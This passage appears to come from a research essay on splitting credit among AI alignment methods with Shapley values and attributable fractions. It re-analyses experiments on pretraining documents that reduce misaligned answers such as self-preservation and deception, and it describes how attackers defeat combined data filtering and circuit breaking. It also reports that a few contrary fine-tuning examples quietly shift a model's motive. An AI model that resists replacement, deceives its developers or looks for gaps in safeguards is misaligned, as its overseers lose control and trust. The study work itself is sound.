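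Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor with the largest fraction on its own. This would credit B with 24 points and A with 4, even though A alone is almost as effective as B.

### Averaging over all orders

Eide and Gefeller also proposed averaging each factor's sequential fraction over all possible orders, which gives 12 points for A and 16 for B. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, note that Cox had proposed the same average in 1985. This average equals the Shapley value, which game theorists have used since 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

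To see why, treat the methods as the members of the group and the joint fraction as their gain. Let F(S) be the joint fraction for a set of methods S. If there are n methods in total and k of them are in S, the Shapley share of a method i is the sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i, of

[k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i added) − F(S)]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the methods in S come before i. In k!(n − k − 1)! of the n! orders, the methods in S come first, then i, then the rest. The second bracket is the sequential fraction of i after the methods in S. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) gives the same weights for the Shapley value as Ferguson and O’Connell give for the average attributable fraction.

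With two methods, each weight is one-half. Each method's share is therefore what it removes when it comes second, plus half of the 16-point overlap, so A gets 4 + 8 = 12 points and B gets 8 + 8 = 16.

The shares of 12 and 16 points equal the main effects in the two-by-two factorial experiment described earlier. With three or more methods, the shares and main effects usually differ. A main effect, which Kargin calls the Banzhaf value, is a method's average effect across all combinations of the other methods, with each combination weighted equally. Main effects need not sum to the total.

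Calculating exact Shapley shares requires a rate for every combination of methods. Epidemiologists can usually predict all of these rates from one statistical model, and when there are too many combinations, Ferguson and O'Connell suggest averaging over about 1,000 random orders. Even this sampling is expensive for a developer who has to train a new model for each combination, since one order of ten methods includes nine combinations between the baseline and the full set.

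Biologists have a similar problem when they disable several genes or groups of nerve cells at once. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats each combination of intact elements as a group of players and measures how well the system works with only those elements.

### Three numbers for three questions

Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, distinguishes several kinds of attributable fraction, suited to different purposes such as planning prevention or dividing legal liability. For alignment methods, three numbers are useful:

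| Question | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the method remove on its own? | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| How much would the rate rise if the developer dropped it from the full set? | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| What is its share of the 28 points that the pair removed? | 12 | 16 | 28 |

Mixing up these numbers can lead to bad decisions. Suppose, as before, that each percentage point of self-preservation costs a company $5,000 a year, and that each method costs $50,000 a year to maintain:

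| Methods kept | Cost of failures | Cost of methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| A | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| B | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| A and B | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |

The company should keep only B. If it has both and tests dropping each one, it finds that A saves $20,000 and B saves $40,000. Both cost more than they save, so it is right to drop A. But if it then drops B based on the same test, its total cost rises to $200,000, the highest in the table, because B saves $120,000 when A is no longer in place. A developer who removes methods one at a time therefore has to measure the remaining ones again after each removal.

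If the company judges each method by its effect when used alone, it makes the opposite mistake, because each method seems worth its $50,000 cost and the company keeps both. The Shapley shares lead to the same mistake, since they are worth $60,000 and $80,000. They may be a fair way to report past results, but they don't show what would change if the company dropped a method. The company needs to compare the total cost of each combination.

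### Adding a copy of B

Suppose another team develops a method that does exactly what B does, so adding it to a model that already has B changes nothing. The developer now lists three methods, but the rate with all three is still 12 percent.

In two of the six possible orders, A comes first and removes 20 points. In the other four, at least one copy of B comes before A, so A removes only 4 points. A's Shapley share is therefore (2 × 20 + 4 × 4)/6, or 9.3 points, down from 12. The two copies of B share the remaining 18.7 points, up from 16.

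| Measure (points) | A | B | Copy of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 20 | 24 | 24 | 68 |
| Loss if dropped from the full set | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Main effect | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley share | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 28 |

A has lost credit although its effect hasn't changed in any situation. With more copies of B, A's share would fall further towards 4 points. The copies don't change the effect of A alone or the loss from dropping A. But dropping either copy of B now makes no difference, so B would wrongly appear useless by this test.

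Exact copies are unlikely, but developers may well list two sets of training examples that teach nearly the same thing. One remedy is to group similar methods, divide the credit between groups and then divide it within each group. A would then keep its 12 points and each copy of B would get 8. *Partitioning methods for multifactorial risk attribution* (Land, Vogel and Gefeller, 2001) reviews attribution methods that arrange risk factors in groups or ordered classes. But someone has to decide which alignment methods belong together, and this is hard when they overlap only partly.

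Shares can also shift in real data when the list of factors changes. Rückinger and colleagues repeated their analysis without high blood pressure, which had an average share of 15.7 percent. The total fell by only 3.7 points because the shares of the other factors rose by a combined 12 points. The share for age rose from 30.9 to 37.4 percent. This test is less clean than the one with the copy of B, because the second statistical model also no longer adjusted for blood pressure.

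### What the axioms establish

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *A Balanced Multimodal Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Robust Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* lists them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. For alignment methods, they mean roughly the following:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total reduction.
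- Symmetry: two methods that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: a method that never changes the rate gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a developer calculates shares for two kinds of failure separately and adds them, the result is the same as calculating shares for the combined number of failures.

These are sensible conditions for a report. Without efficiency, for example, teams could claim a total of 44 points when the rate fell by only 28. But the axioms apply to a given list of methods and don't determine which methods belong on it. All four hold whether or not the list includes the copy of B, and symmetry requires the copy to get as much credit as the original.

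They also don't determine the scale. Fuchs and Berger describe a multiplicative version by Land and Gefeller, which divides up the fraction of cases that remain. A leaves 50 percent of cases if it comes first and 75 percent (12 of 16) if it comes second, and the square root of their product is 61 percent. The same calculation for B gives 49 percent. Multiplying 61 percent by 49 percent gives the 30 percent of cases that remain with both methods. A gets 41 percent of the credit on this scale, compared with 43 percent on the additive scale. The difference is small here but could be larger in other cases.

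Fuchs and Berger object to the averaging itself. They say it tries to "divide the indivisible", a phrase they borrow from the statistician Pratt. They prefer to credit a factor only with what it removes when it comes last, which they call the directly attributable fraction, and to report the rest of its effect separately as confounded with other factors. For A, this makes 10 percent of baseline cases directly attributable and 40 percent confounded.

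Fuchs and Berger's measure shows how much of A's effect overlaps with B's, but it doesn't help someone who has to divide the whole reduction, because it leaves 16 of the 28 points unassigned. There is no basis in the four measured rates for splitting the overlap equally. Dividing all 28 points in proportion to each method's effect when used alone would give A 11.3 points and B 16.7.

Kargin suggests reporting how much a share varies between orders. A removes 20 or 4 points, so its share of 12 has a standard deviation of 8 points. B's is also 8, since both players in a two-player game always have the same variance. Kargin uses the standard deviations to test whether four risk factors for heart attacks have statistically significant shares. This is misleading, because the variation doesn't come from limited data. The rates for A and B are exact, and the standard deviation is still 8 points.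 A report would be clearer if it gave A's share as 12 points and added that A removes 4 or 20, depending on whether B is already in place.

### Impossible orders

Suppose method A filters the text used in pretraining and method B is a form of post-training. A developer can't apply B first and A afterwards, but the Shapley share still gives that order half the weight.

The 4 points that A removes after B are a real difference between a model trained with B only and one trained with both methods. The order in the calculation only determines which models are compared. If B will certainly follow, A will improve the finished model by 4 points, so it would be wrong to present the average as what a developer should expect from A when deciding how to pretrain a model.

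Credit is harder to divide when some combinations of methods can't exist. For example, a post-training method might teach the model to apply written rules that it learned in pretraining. If the pretraining text didn't include those rules, the model has nothing to apply, so the developer can't measure the post-training method's effect on its own. In that case it makes sense to average only over the orders in which the methods can be added.

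The order of risk factors for a disease can be just as uncertain. *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) defends averaging partly on the grounds that many risk factors for heart disease occur at the same time, so any single order would be arbitrary. The same is true of two post-training methods that a developer mixes into a single stage of training, but less so of pretraining and post-training.

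### Crediting methods in causal order

Another option is to credit the methods in the order they act. A, the pretraining method, would get 20 points and B would get the remaining 8.

Mason and Tu propose a version of this for cases where one risk factor leads to another. In their main example, smoking in pregnancy makes low birth weight more likely, and both raise the risk of mild intellectual disability. They first calculate the attributable fraction of smoking in the ordinary way, which includes the cases smoking causes by lowering birth weight. With their invented numbers, the fraction is 26.7 percent.

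They then work out how common low birth weight would be if smoking had no effect on it. It is 1.2 times as common among smokers' children, so they divide the 500 smokers' children with low birth weight by 1.2 to get 417 and move the other 83 into the normal-birth-weight group. Finally, they use the adjusted numbers to calculate the fraction for low birth weight, which is 18.3 percent of the original cases. The two fractions sum to the joint fraction, 45 percent.

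If the extra risks from the two factors don't sum to the joint extra risk, Mason and Tu report the difference as a separate interaction. In another of their examples, the separate fractions sum to 33.3 percent and the joint fraction is 52.4 percent, so the interaction accounts for 19 percent, or 8 of the 42 cases. If A and B don't influence each other's targets, the same approach would credit A with 20 points and B with 24, and list an interaction of −16. The total is still 28, and readers can see the overlap, which would otherwise be hidden in one method's share.

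Sequential fractions come from the joint fractions, so they include any interaction, but they assign all of it to whichever factor comes later. Mason and Tu are therefore not quite right to criticise Eide and Gefeller's fractions for assuming no interaction.

Dividing credit by causal order also has a drawback. It gives the pretraining team the whole overlap between A and B simply because pretraining happens first. This makes sense for measuring what post-training added to the model the developer already had. It is harder to defend as a judgement of which team's work mattered more, since B alone would have removed more cases than A alone.

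Credit can be divided without a fixed order even when causes affect each other. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell modelled how ten risk factors for stroke influence one another, then averaged each factor's share over 10,000 random orders. Physical inactivity, which can raise blood pressure, had a share of 19.5 percent. When they ignored such indirect effects, its share fell to 16.5 percent, but the total for all ten factors was 88.6 percent both times. A developer who trains a model for every combination of methods doesn't need to work out how the methods influence one another, because the measured rates already include those effects.

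### Charitable funders and research programmes

Charitable funders have a similar debate about how to count their impact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines a funder's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the funder minus its value without them. Sempere argues that this measure is misleading when several parties contribute and that the Shapley value works better.

Suppose two foundations each pay half the cost of developing method B, and the project would have failed without both grants. Each foundation can then claim the full 24 points that B removes when used alone, for a total of 48. If instead each foundation would have paid the whole cost had the other refused, neither grant made a difference on its own, and neither foundation can claim any points. The Shapley value gives each foundation 12 points in both situations. *Shapley values an introductory example*,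 a forum post that explains the method, cautions that there is no mathematically "correct" way of assigning credit.

Counterfactual impact can also lead to bad decisions in the second situation. If both foundations withdraw because each expects the other to pay, nobody develops B. This is the same mistake as dropping both A and B because each is unnecessary when the other is present. The foundations can avoid it by agreeing on who will pay.

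But using shares to decide where to give money can also go wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines four people who can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform together. One of them could instead save ten other people alone elsewhere, and a fifth person would then take the empty place. If that rescuer leaves, 110 people survive instead of 100. But if each rescuer takes credit for a quarter of the miners, staying seems to save 25 lives and leaving only ten. Shapley shares don't solve this, because dividing the 100 lives among all five potential rescuers still gives each of them 20, which is more than ten.

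A funder of alignment research could make the same mistake. Suppose developers already use A, and the funder can pay for either B or a new method, C. On top of A, B would remove 8 points and C would remove 10, so the funder should choose C if the costs are equal. A funder who compared B's Shapley share of 16 points with C's 10 would choose B instead.

Shares could also distort research if funders used them to reward teams. The team behind B could raise its credit from 16 to 18.7 points by presenting a near-copy of B as a second method. But if the team behind A listed it as two separate steps that work only together, A's total credit would fall from 12 to 9.3 points. Funders would therefore need to decide what counts as a separate method before calculating Shapley shares.

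## Experiments that combine training methods against one disposition

The rates for methods A and B are invented. To see how real training methods combine, we need the same four rates for them. Tice and colleagues published enough results to get these rates for several pairs of methods. They mainly studied whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves and did not calculate interactions, but we can do so from their rates.

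### Filtered text, added documents and post-training

Their 6.9-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a shorter stage, then used 50 billion tokens of longer and better text, including multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test's format. These two stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to act as an assistant. Every model then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

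The models differ in the text about AI they were trained on. For some, the researchers dropped any document that contained a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "deceives". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. For others, they added about 2,800 synthetic documents for each main test question. In these documents, an AI system faces a situation from the test and chooses the aligned action, often after considering the misaligned one. For a third group, they added matching documents in which the AI system misbehaves.

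The researchers also varied when the models trained on the added documents. Some trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and some only during midtraining. Others trained on them in a short extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout.

They tested each post-trained model without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) and with three different ones. The prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant, a helpful AI assistant, or a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) AI assistant. The first table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the main questions:

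| Training text | Base model | Post-trained, no prompt | "AI" prompt | "Helpful" prompt | HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary + good AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary + good AI, midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary + good AI, at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
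| Filtered + good AI, throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| Filtered + good AI, midtraining | 2.3 | 20.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| Filtered + good AI, at the end | 2.8 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
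| Llama-2 7B (for comparison) | – | 44.1 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 18.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B (for comparison) | – | 17.3 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B (for comparison) | – | 15.2 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 |

The second table gives the same percentages for the separate questions, for which the researchers wrote no documents:

| Training text | Base model | Post-trained, no prompt | "AI" prompt | "Helpful" prompt | HHH prompt |
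|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 21.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary + good AI, throughout | 5.9 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary + good AI, midtraining | 4.3 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary + good AI, at the end | 0.6 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| Filtered + good AI, throughout | 4.0 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Filtered + good AI, midtraining | 0.8 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
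| Filtered + good AI, at the end | 1.5 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, throughout | 40.1 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, midtraining | 59.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary + bad AI, at the end | 67.9 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2 7B (for comparison) | – | 42.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 15.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B (for comparison) | – | 11.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
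| OLMo-3 7B (for comparison) | – | 11.4 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 10.1 |

A model that guessed between the two possible answers would give the misaligned one half of the time, which is close to the baseline rate of 44.7 percent. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, whatever the answers were. Some of its misaligned answers may therefore be guesses rather than signs of a disposition.

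### Post-training after the added documents

In the rounded figures given earlier, the documents alone reduce the rate on the main questions from 45 to 9 percent, which removes a fraction of 80 percent. Post-training with the HHH prompt reduces it from 45 to 34 percent, a fraction of 24 percent. These fractions sum to 104 percent, but the rate with everything applied is also 9 percent, so the joint fraction is 80 percent. The product rule predicts a rate of 9 × 34/45, or 6.8 percent.

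So the combination did no better than the documents alone. But these cells reflect the effects of both post-training and a prompt. The next table separates the prompts and uses the unrounded rates.

| Questions and prompt | Fraction, documents alone | Fraction, post-training alone | Joint fraction | Predicted rate | Measured rate | Ratio contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, no prompt | 79% | 22% | 70% | 7.2% | 13.2% | 1.8 |
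| Main, "AI" | 79% | 8% | 72% | 8.4% | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Main, "helpful" | 79% | 10% | 68% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 1.7 |
| Main, HHH | 79% | 25% | 79% | 6.9% | 9.3% | 1.3 |
| Separate, no prompt | 85% | 26% | 76% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 2.2 |
| Separate, HHH | 85% | 21% | 82% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 1.5 |

The measured rate is higher than the prediction in every row, which indicates redundancy. The gap is largest without a prompt, where post-training removes 22 percent of the cases in the untreated model but raises the treated model's rate from 9.2 to 13.2 percent.

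The prompt seems to work in the opposite direction. Among post-trained models, the HHH prompt lowers the untreated model's rate only from 34.9 to 33.5 percent, but lowers the treated model's rate from 13.2 to 9.3 percent. The product rule predicts 12.7 percent for the treated model with the prompt, so the ratio contrast between documents and prompt is 0.73, which indicates synergy. The contrast for the mixed cells is the product of the two effects, 1.84 × 0.73 = 1.35. Looking only at the mixed cells, one would see mild redundancy and miss both effects.

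The synergy is uncertain, since the gap is slightly less than twice the standard error implied by the published error bars, but there is a plausible reason for it. Tice and colleagues think that a model learns from its training text how AI systems tend to behave, and draws on this when it has to act as one. If so, telling the model that it is an AI assistant would bring out what it has learned about AI systems. The "AI" prompt raised the rate by 6 points for the model trained on ordinary text, barely changed it for the filtered model, and slightly lowered it for the model with good documents throughout. The model with filtered text and good documents at the end doesn't fit this pattern, since the prompt raised its rate from 11.9 to 14.5 percent.

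### Why post-training made the treated model worse

Tice and colleagues call the rise from 9.2 to 13.2 percent slight and attribute it to a mismatch in the data. The added documents are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The safety examples in post-training are mostly about users who ask for dangerous or toxic material. Learning to refuse such requests might do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

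The mismatch explains why post-training didn't help the treated model, but it is less clear why post-training did harm. The rate rose much more in other treated models, from 6.0 to 24.2 percent with documents only in midtraining and from 0.9 to 15.2 percent with documents at the end. Post-training moved most of the models' rates towards the middle. Rates fell in the models trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems, and the filtered model's rate stayed at 31 percent.

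The rise in misalignment probably came from something more specific to post-training than ordinary forgetting, in which any further training weakens what a model learned before. Perhaps it was the change from continuing a text to answering as an assistant. When the researchers trained finished models on another 1.9 million conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, the misalignment rates barely moved. Part of the rise could also come from the test, because the questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI and those for the post-trained models did not. This can't be the whole explanation, since the treated model's rate was still 12.4 percent when its questions included that statement.

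Adding the documents about misbehaving AI systems throughout training raised the base model's rate from 44.7 to 50.8 percent. But after post-training, the model trained on them had a rate of 26.9 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it later. This would be a strong form of synergy, and testing each method separately would have missed it. However, the result comes from a single model, and the same kind of documents raised the rate after post-training when they were added only in midtraining or at the end.

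### Filtering together with added documents

In the base models, filtering and adding documents overlap less than one might expect from two methods that both change what a model reads about AI. Filtering alone has a preventable fraction of 31 percent, and adding documents throughout training has one of 79 percent. These sum to 110 percent, the same as for A and B in the running example, but the joint fraction is 91 percent, compared with 70 percent in that example. The measured rate of 4.2 percent is below the 6.4 percent that the product rule predicts.

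The direction changes when the documents come at a different stage, or after post-training:

| Models (main questions) | Filtering alone | Documents alone | Predicted for both | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, documents throughout | 30.9% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Base, documents in midtraining | 30.9% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Base, documents at the end | 30.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Post-trained, no prompt, throughout | 30.8% | 13.2% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
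| Post-trained, no prompt, midtraining | 30.8% | 24.2% | 21.4% | 20.4% |
| Post-trained, no prompt, at the end | 30.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Post-trained, HHH prompt, throughout | 27.7% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Post-trained, HHH prompt, midtraining | 27.7% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Post-trained, HHH prompt, at the end | 27.7% | 9.4% | 7.8% | 12.4% |

The pair does better than predicted in five rows and worse in four, which shows no sign of a consistent interaction. A developer estimating the combined rate from the separate rates would have come within about 5 points every time. On the separate questions, the base model with documents throughout had a rate of 4.0 percent, compared with the 3.2 percent the rule predicts.

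Filtering lowers the rate by 14 percentage points on its own and by 5 once the documents are in place. Tice and colleagues conclude that this added gain is marginal and not worth the effort, which is fair in percentage points. But those 5 points are more than half of the cases that remain with the documents alone, so filtering could be worth considerable effort to a developer whose remaining risk is proportional to the remaining cases. A better argument against filtering is that its benefit was inconsistent after post-training, when the rate without a prompt was higher with filtering (15.6 percent) than without it (13.2 percent).

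The category "documents about well-behaved AI" also covers more than one method. The researchers tried fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, but it worked far less well than documents about the risky situations in the test. An assessor therefore can't assume that another set of positive documents would have a preventable fraction of 79 percent or combine with other methods in the same way.

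### When fine-tuning leaves the motive open

In the experiments so far, post-training did not target the behaviour being tested. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when midtraining and fine-tuning are about the same task. It builds on model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The base model is trained on many synthetic documents about the specification before it is fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues found that this first step influences what the model learns from the examples.

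A task invented by Baines and colleagues shows the proposed mechanism most clearly. A model works as a dispatcher and assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, whose rules favour qualified crews that have had less work and contain nothing about cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. In midtraining, some models read about dispatchers who follow the charter and others about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learn the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest.

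The examples teach the model what to do but not why, because either motive could explain every example. Midtraining describes a motive but gives the model less practice at the task. If the model interprets the examples using what it read in midtraining, then midtraining determines which motive it infers from them. The methods would then be synergistic, because each supplies something the other lacks.

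The results fit this account. In later tests, the crew the charter called for was not the cheapest one. A model with about 110 billion parameters, trained on documents about the charter, followed it 90 percent of the time. When the same model was trained instead on documents about maximising profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 13 percent of the time. In the reverse experiment, 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92 to 46 percent. The first result also makes sense if midtraining only breaks ties. After the replacement, only the lowest price explains all of the examples, so there is no tie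 to break. Ordinary conversations with the model did not reveal the change.

Midtraining seems to help most with rules that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. In another experiment, the examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. Models learned those five rules fully with or without midtraining, so midtraining was redundant there. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in one with 27 billion parameters. If we count every failure to comply as a case, these are preventable fractions of 42 and 15 percent. The same two methods can overlap completely on one part of a test and hardly at all on another, so their overall interaction depends on how many questions the test has of each kind.

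The gain on the two rules shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of them from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. In a second invented task, models read about a fictional version of Python and then practised half of its unusual rules, which improved their performance on those rules but worsened it on the rest. The decline on unpractised rules resembles the rise in misalignment that Tice and colleagues saw after post-training on a different kind of safety problem.

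Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining has "positive, synergistic effects" when post-training fully specifies the desired behaviour. Their comparison on the two uncovered rules measures what midtraining adds to fine-tuning, which is a sequential fraction. Establishing synergy on a stated scale would also require measuring the effect of midtraining on those rules without the fine-tuning. Most of their conditions used a single training run, though the main results held at three model sizes.

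The training algorithm also matters. In a different model, the researchers replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The advantage from reading about the charter shrank from 34 to 8 percent. According to Baines and colleagues, a group at Anthropic found that the benefits of documents about its model's constitution can survive reinforcement learning, while a group at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

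Harmful training can also undo the benefit of good pretraining. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly. All four did, and the model pretrained on the good documents did not behave consistently better than the others.

### Safeguards that cover different attacks

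Two methods can also work well together because each covers situations the other misses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, though it concerns what a model knows rather than what it is disposed to do. The researchers wanted to prevent people from using openly available models to get information related to biological weapons. Having such a model refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because anyone can download it and retrain it.

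One safeguard was to filter text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The other, circuit breaking, trains the finished model to scramble its internal processing whenever such topics come up. The table simplifies the results:

| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model on biology texts | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Gives the model a text that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
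| Retrains the model and gives it the text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A filtered model has little dangerous knowledge for retraining to bring back, and it withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. But it still answers correctly if the attacker supplies the information. Circuit breaking stops the model from using the supplied text, but retraining quickly undoes this protection, even when the training data is harmless encyclopedia articles. An attacker can therefore defeat both defenses by retraining the model to disable circuit breaking and then supplying the information that was filtered out.

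Suppose a test has 50 attacks by retraining and 50 with a supplied text, and that filtering and circuit breaking each stop all the attacks of one kind and none of the other. Each safeguard has a preventable fraction of 50 percent. Together they stop all 100 attacks, whereas the product rule predicts 75. If attackers then learn to use both methods in the same attack, the joint fraction falls to zero. The joint fraction measured on the first 100 attacks would be correct for those attacks but would greatly overstate the protection against the combined ones.

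Evidence about how methods combine against dangerous knowledge is a weak guide to how they combine against a disposition. A model may protect itself from replacement without an attacker provoking it, and then the mix of situations won't shift in response to the safeguards unless the model itself looks for gaps in them. Dispositions also seem harder to filter out. On one version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but the model that Tice and colleagues trained on text with little mention of AI still chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time. Adding documents, however, worked better against the disposition than against dangerous knowledge. It was the strongest method against misaligned choices, but when O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about biology, they found no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and the model's test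 scores sometimes went up.

### The order of training steps

Sequential fractions and Shapley shares assume that a set of methods produces the same final rate whatever order the developer applies them in. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption for three kinds of changes to a finished model: knowledge editing, which corrects individual facts; unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge; and compression, which makes the model smaller. The researchers tried 417 combinations, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and applied each pair in both orders.

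They report an order-free error, which measures how far the result falls short of perfect, and an order sensitivity, which is the difference between the two orders. (Their formula for the error uses the worse order, but the published values are only possible if they used the better one.) From these we can recover how well the edited facts survived in each order:

| Editing method | Unlearning method | Editing success, better order | Editing success, worse order |
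|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Gradient ascent | 100% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Gradient difference | 99% | 32% |
| MEMIT | Gradient difference | 93% | 53% |
| Full fine-tuning | RMU | 100% | 99% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, but it also damages other knowledge and presumably erases any edits made before it. RMU disturbs only the model's internal response to the unwanted topics, and the order of the methods hardly matters when it is used. LoRA and gradient ascent have no single joint effect, because together they can preserve all of the edits or none, depending on the order. Calculating Shapley shares would therefore require a separate rate for each order of the methods instead of one for each set.

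No single order worked best for every method. Editing usually worked better after compression, while unlearning usually worked better before it. Scores on a general knowledge test were also a poor guide to the effects of order. For one pair of editing and compression methods, the score was the same in both orders, but editing success differed by 24 points.

Later research has addressed parts of the problem. O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers, went on to work on both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for studying a related question, whether a defence against one risk makes a model more vulnerable to another. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it leak more about its training data. The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Waheed and colleagues mention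 that defences can also conflict when combined, but they concentrate on how a single defence affects other risks.

For alignment training, the closest evidence on order comes from varying the stage at which models train on the added documents. In Tice and colleagues' base models, adding documents later worked better. The rate was 9.2 percent with documents throughout, 6.0 percent with documents in midtraining and 0.9 percent with documents at the end. After post-training, the same models had rates of 13.2, 24.2 and 15.2 percent without a prompt. A developer who chose the stage by testing base models would have expected documents at the end to be ten times as effective as documents throughout, but would have ended up with a slightly worse model, though one that needed only a tenth of the synthetic text. The experiment shows that timing matters, but it doesn't measure order sensitivity in the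 earlier sense because it didn't reverse the order of two stages.

### Overlap, new failures and chance

The added documents and post-training may prevent the same misaligned answers. This overlap could at most leave post-training with no benefit for the treated model, so it can't explain the rise in its misalignment rate from 9.2 to 13.2 percent. Unless the rise is due to chance or to the change in test questions, post-training must have caused misaligned answers to some questions that the treated model had previously got right. That would violate the assumption, used earlier to sort the cases for A and B, that methods never cause new failures. The four rates don't show how many answers got worse and how many improved. Comparing the answers to each question before and after post-training would give a better idea.

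It is also unlikely that the explanation is a set of questions no method can fix. The base model trained on the documents at the end got only 0.9 percent of the main questions wrong, so even a model of this size can learn to answer nearly all of them.

Chance is harder to exclude, because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model. Without a prompt, the measured rate is 6 points above the product rule's prediction. If the rates of all four models vary independently between runs with the same standard deviation, a standard deviation of about 2.4 points would be enough to make this gap compatible with no interaction. With the HHH prompt, the gap is 2.4 points, and a standard deviation of about 1 point would be enough. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable between runs, but nobody has measured how much these rates vary. The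 redundancy appears with all four prompts and on both sets of questions, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the test. An unlucky training run could still explain it, because the same few models produced all of these results.

Even if the interaction is real, it may not apply to other pairs of methods. The documents described the situations used in the test, while the post-training data were mostly unrelated to them. Post-training on deception and power seeking might remove many of the cases that the documents leave, or it might remove the same cases that the documents already do.

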